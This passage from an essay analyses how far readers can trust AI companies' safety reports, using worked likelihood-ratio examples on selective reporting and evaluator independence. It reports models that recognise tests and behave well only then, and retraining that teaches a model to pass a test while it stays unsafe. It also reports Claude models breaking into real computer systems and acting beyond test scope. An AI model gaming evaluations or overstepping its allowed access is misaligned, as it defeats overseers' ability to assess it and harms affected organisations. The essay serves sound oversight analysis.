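An evaluator can also soften its own report even when the company has no veto over it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no cash from those companies for its work but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges points out is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through other organisations, to investors in Anthropic.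 METR is also there at Anthropic's invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw.

None of this shows that METR has changed a verdict, but a reader can allow for the possibility. Suppose an evaluator under no pressure has a 0.8 probability of giving a favourable verdict when the risk is low and 0.2 when it isn't, and that pressure turns one in four of its unfavourable verdicts into favourable ones. Those probabilities rise to 0.85 and 0.4, so the likelihood ratio of a favourable verdict drops from 4 to 2.1. An unfavourable verdict is still four times as likely when the risk isn't low, because the pressure makes such verdicts rarer by the same proportion in both cases. If Gyges is right about METR, readers should discount its agreement that the risk was low, but not its criticism of Anthropic's evidence.

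### When a company publishes bad news

According to Fortune, by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had misbehaved. These look like evidence against the company's own interest, which normally needs no discount. Anthropic's August report contains similar admissions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through several, such as that agents ran without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz notes that the company didn't have to reveal them, but these admissions are reassuring only if we presume that it hasn't left out anything worse.

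Some bad news can help a company. A model that can break into computer systems is alarming, but it also sounds like a very capable product. Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research could help the company whether it is high or low. A low figure keeps the company below its warning threshold, while a high one might appeal to investors, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October. As with the company whose investors and workers both see its profits, readers can't tell in which direction Anthropic would have wanted to bias the estimate.

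*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to the charge of ulterior motives. Amodei lists safety decisions that cost the company money, including strict filters on biological topics. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly, but suspects that other considerations forced the company to make several of them. It is also reasonable to ask whether publishing a result went against the company's financial interest. A report that a model is powerful may attract customers, so it deserves more suspicion than a report that the company failed to monitor the model, which is much harder to use as advertising.

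A company may also admit a problem because it expects the news to come out anyway. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported a separate incident from its own testing of a Claude model. If a company expects others to publish, publishing first is only weak evidence of its honesty, though the facts it reports are no less reliable.

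### Setting the discount step by step

These considerations can be put in order. To set a calibrated discount for a company's safety result, a reader can go through five steps:

1. State the claim precisely, including which model it covers and on what date, and work out which way the company's interests point. Cotra warns that many companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.
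2. List what outsiders can check, such as a method they can repeat or a model they can test for themselves.
3. Estimate how many tests, attempts or versions of the model went unreported.
4. Find out who could block, cut or delay the report, and whether they did.
5. Recompute the likelihood ratio by asking how probable it is that this report would have appeared if the claim were true, and if it were false.

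A hypothetical case shows how the last step depends on the third. A company tests a model for a dangerous behaviour, using a test that flags an unsafe model with probability 0.6 and a safe one with probability 0.05. If the company runs the test once and reports the result either way, a clean result has a likelihood ratio for safety of 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4. A reader who initially gave the model a 0.5 probability of being safe should raise it to 0.70.

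Now suppose the company can run the test up to three times and reports only a clean run. A safe model will almost certainly produce one. An unsafe model fails to do so only if the test flags it every time, which has probability 0.6³, or 0.216. The likelihood ratio is

(1 − 0.05³) / (1 − 0.6³) = 0.9999 / 0.784 ≈ 1.3

and the reader should move only to 0.56.

| Runs the company could make | Likelihood ratio of one reported clean run | Credence that the model is safe, starting from 0.5 |
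|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.50 |

A reader who thinks the company was equally likely to have run the test once or up to three times gets a ratio of about 1.6 and a credence of 0.62. If the company had run the test exactly three times and published every result, three clean runs would give a ratio of 13, while two clean runs and one flag would give a ratio of 0.47, which counts against safety. Under the selective policy, a company with the same mixed results could publish only a clean run. These figures assume the runs are independent. If a flaw in the test makes it miss the same problem every time, three clean runs give a ratio below 13.

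The model itself can also weaken the test, in a way that no reform of the company's reporting would fix. Suppose an unsafe model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, so that the test flags it with probability 0.3. Even a scrupulous company's single clean run then has a ratio of only 1.4, and a clean run picked from up to three runs has a ratio of 1.03.

AI companies have a better reason than drug makers to repeat a test, because they can change the model in between. Suppose a test flags a model, leaving the reader with a credence of only 0.08 that it is safe, and the company then retrains the model and reports a clean second run. Assume retraining has an even chance of making an unsafe model safe. If the problem stays as visible as before when retraining fails, the reader's credence after the clean run should be 0.73. If the model instead learns to pass this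 test while remaining unsafe, the credence should be 0.53, which is what the reader could expect from the retraining alone. Cotra points out that outsiders find it hard to tell which of these has happened when companies report good scores on alignment tests. A test that the company didn't use while retraining the model would give the reader much better evidence.

### A method that others can repeat

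Companies sometimes publish techniques, such as a way of training models to deceive less, that university researchers can test on openly available models. The company may have tried many techniques and published the one that worked. But once others have tested that technique and published their results, whether or not it worked, how the company chose it matters much less.

The table shows how quickly the discount loses its importance as independent teams report successful replications of a technique. It uses the probabilities from the five-study example and gives the reader's credence that the technique works, starting from 0.5.

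| Successful replications | Company ran one study | Company ran five and published one | Reader ignores the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

A reader who is unsure about the company's conduct has to choose between quite different credences before anyone replicates the result, but after three replications the choice hardly matters. Even a reader who ignores companies' results benefits from the company's paper, because without it the other teams might not have known what to try.

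The replications support the technique on the models those teams used. If the company claims that the technique also works on its own larger models, outsiders can't replicate that result, and the full discount for unreported attempts applies to it.

### A claim that a model is safe

In August, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. The company had an obvious interest in readers believing this. Outsiders could test the capabilities of its released models, but they couldn't observe its internal monitoring or count the alignment tests it had run and the versions of each model it had tried. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but didn't, and METR said so.

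The parts of the evidence for the claim therefore deserve different discounts. The argument that the models weren't capable enough needs the smallest discount, since METR accepted it and has tested Anthropic's models itself. Readers should give much less weight to alignment tests that found no problems, for the reasons in the invented case. The public evidence about monitoring should probably count for very little, since evaluators thought less of the monitoring after they saw the withheld examples.

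A reader who does all this can still conclude that the risk was low in July. But that conclusion would depend mostly on those particular models' limited abilities, so it gives little reassurance about more capable ones. A reader who took the report at face value, and credited the safeguards and training as much as the lack of ability, would wrongly be just as confident about the next model.

These reviews also took place when the evaluators thought the risk was low. A company has more reason to cut or delay a report when the findings are alarming, and the published reviews don't show how well the arrangements would work in that case.

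### A report of a failure

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found them by scanning about 141,000 records of its models' tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In August, while preparing records to share with METR, the company discovered a set that the first scan had missed, and found a fourth break-in. It then searched about 481 million records, using an automated first stage to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious.

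Readers have little reason to doubt that the four break-ins happened. They have more reason to doubt the count, because a company can report only the failures it finds, and it chooses how hard to look. The earlier count of three was too low, which the company discovered while preparing to show its records to someone else. Four is a much better estimate after the larger search, but it still depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

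The company's explanation deserves a larger discount than the facts do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from that position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, blames a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

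AISI's incident helps readers choose between these explanations, because its testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. A misconfiguration can't account for those nine. AISI also reported the total number of runs, so readers can calculate a rate of 21% for that test, which they couldn't do from a list of incidents alone. Nineteen published cases of misbehaving agents could mean that OpenAI's agents misbehave often, that OpenAI looks harder for misbehaviour than its competitors do, or that it runs a great many agents.

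Readers who treat a longer list of failures as proof of a worse company penalise companies for searching more. A company that scans 481 million records will find more failures than a company that scans 141,000, even if their models behave identically. Readers should therefore consider how each company searched before comparing the failures they reported.

### Evidence that only the companies can produce

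Readers who ignore everything AI companies publish about safety because they think these discounts are guesswork would miss some evidence that outsiders can't collect. Drug companies fund most of the influential drug trials, but a university can run its own, whereas it can't examine an unreleased AI model, its training data, or the records of how it behaved inside the company.

Some failures happen before outsiders would normally see the model. One example is a breach of the AI company Hugging Face that involved an OpenAI model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of the model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in its development. It adds that some of the most severe risks may come from models that a company uses internally, long before release.

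Consistently rejecting company evidence would also mean rejecting most of what independent evaluators know. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, depended on the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part in its assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own organisations. It would also mean rejecting the companies' admissions of failure, which are often the strongest evidence they publish. In the invented case, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.4 in favour of safety, whereas a flag from a single reported run has a ratio of 0.6/0.05, or 12, against it.

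This is a good reason to read company research, but it doesn't make the research stronger evidence. The likelihood ratio of a clean run picked from up to three is 1.3, whether or not anyone else could have run the test. A company that is the only possible source has more opportunity to select which results it reports, because nobody can contradict it. If a ratio of 1.3 is too weak to justify a decision, the reader has to decide without good evidence or ask the company for more.

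Cotra wants the companies to publish far more about how they manage these risks, and wants outside investigators to produce new evidence instead of only checking what companies already claim. A company confident in its model has a reason to cooperate. In the invented case, it could commit in advance to running the test three times and let an evaluator publish every result. If the model is safe, there is an 86% chance that all three runs will be clean. That result would give readers evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13, compared with 1.3 for a hand-picked run.
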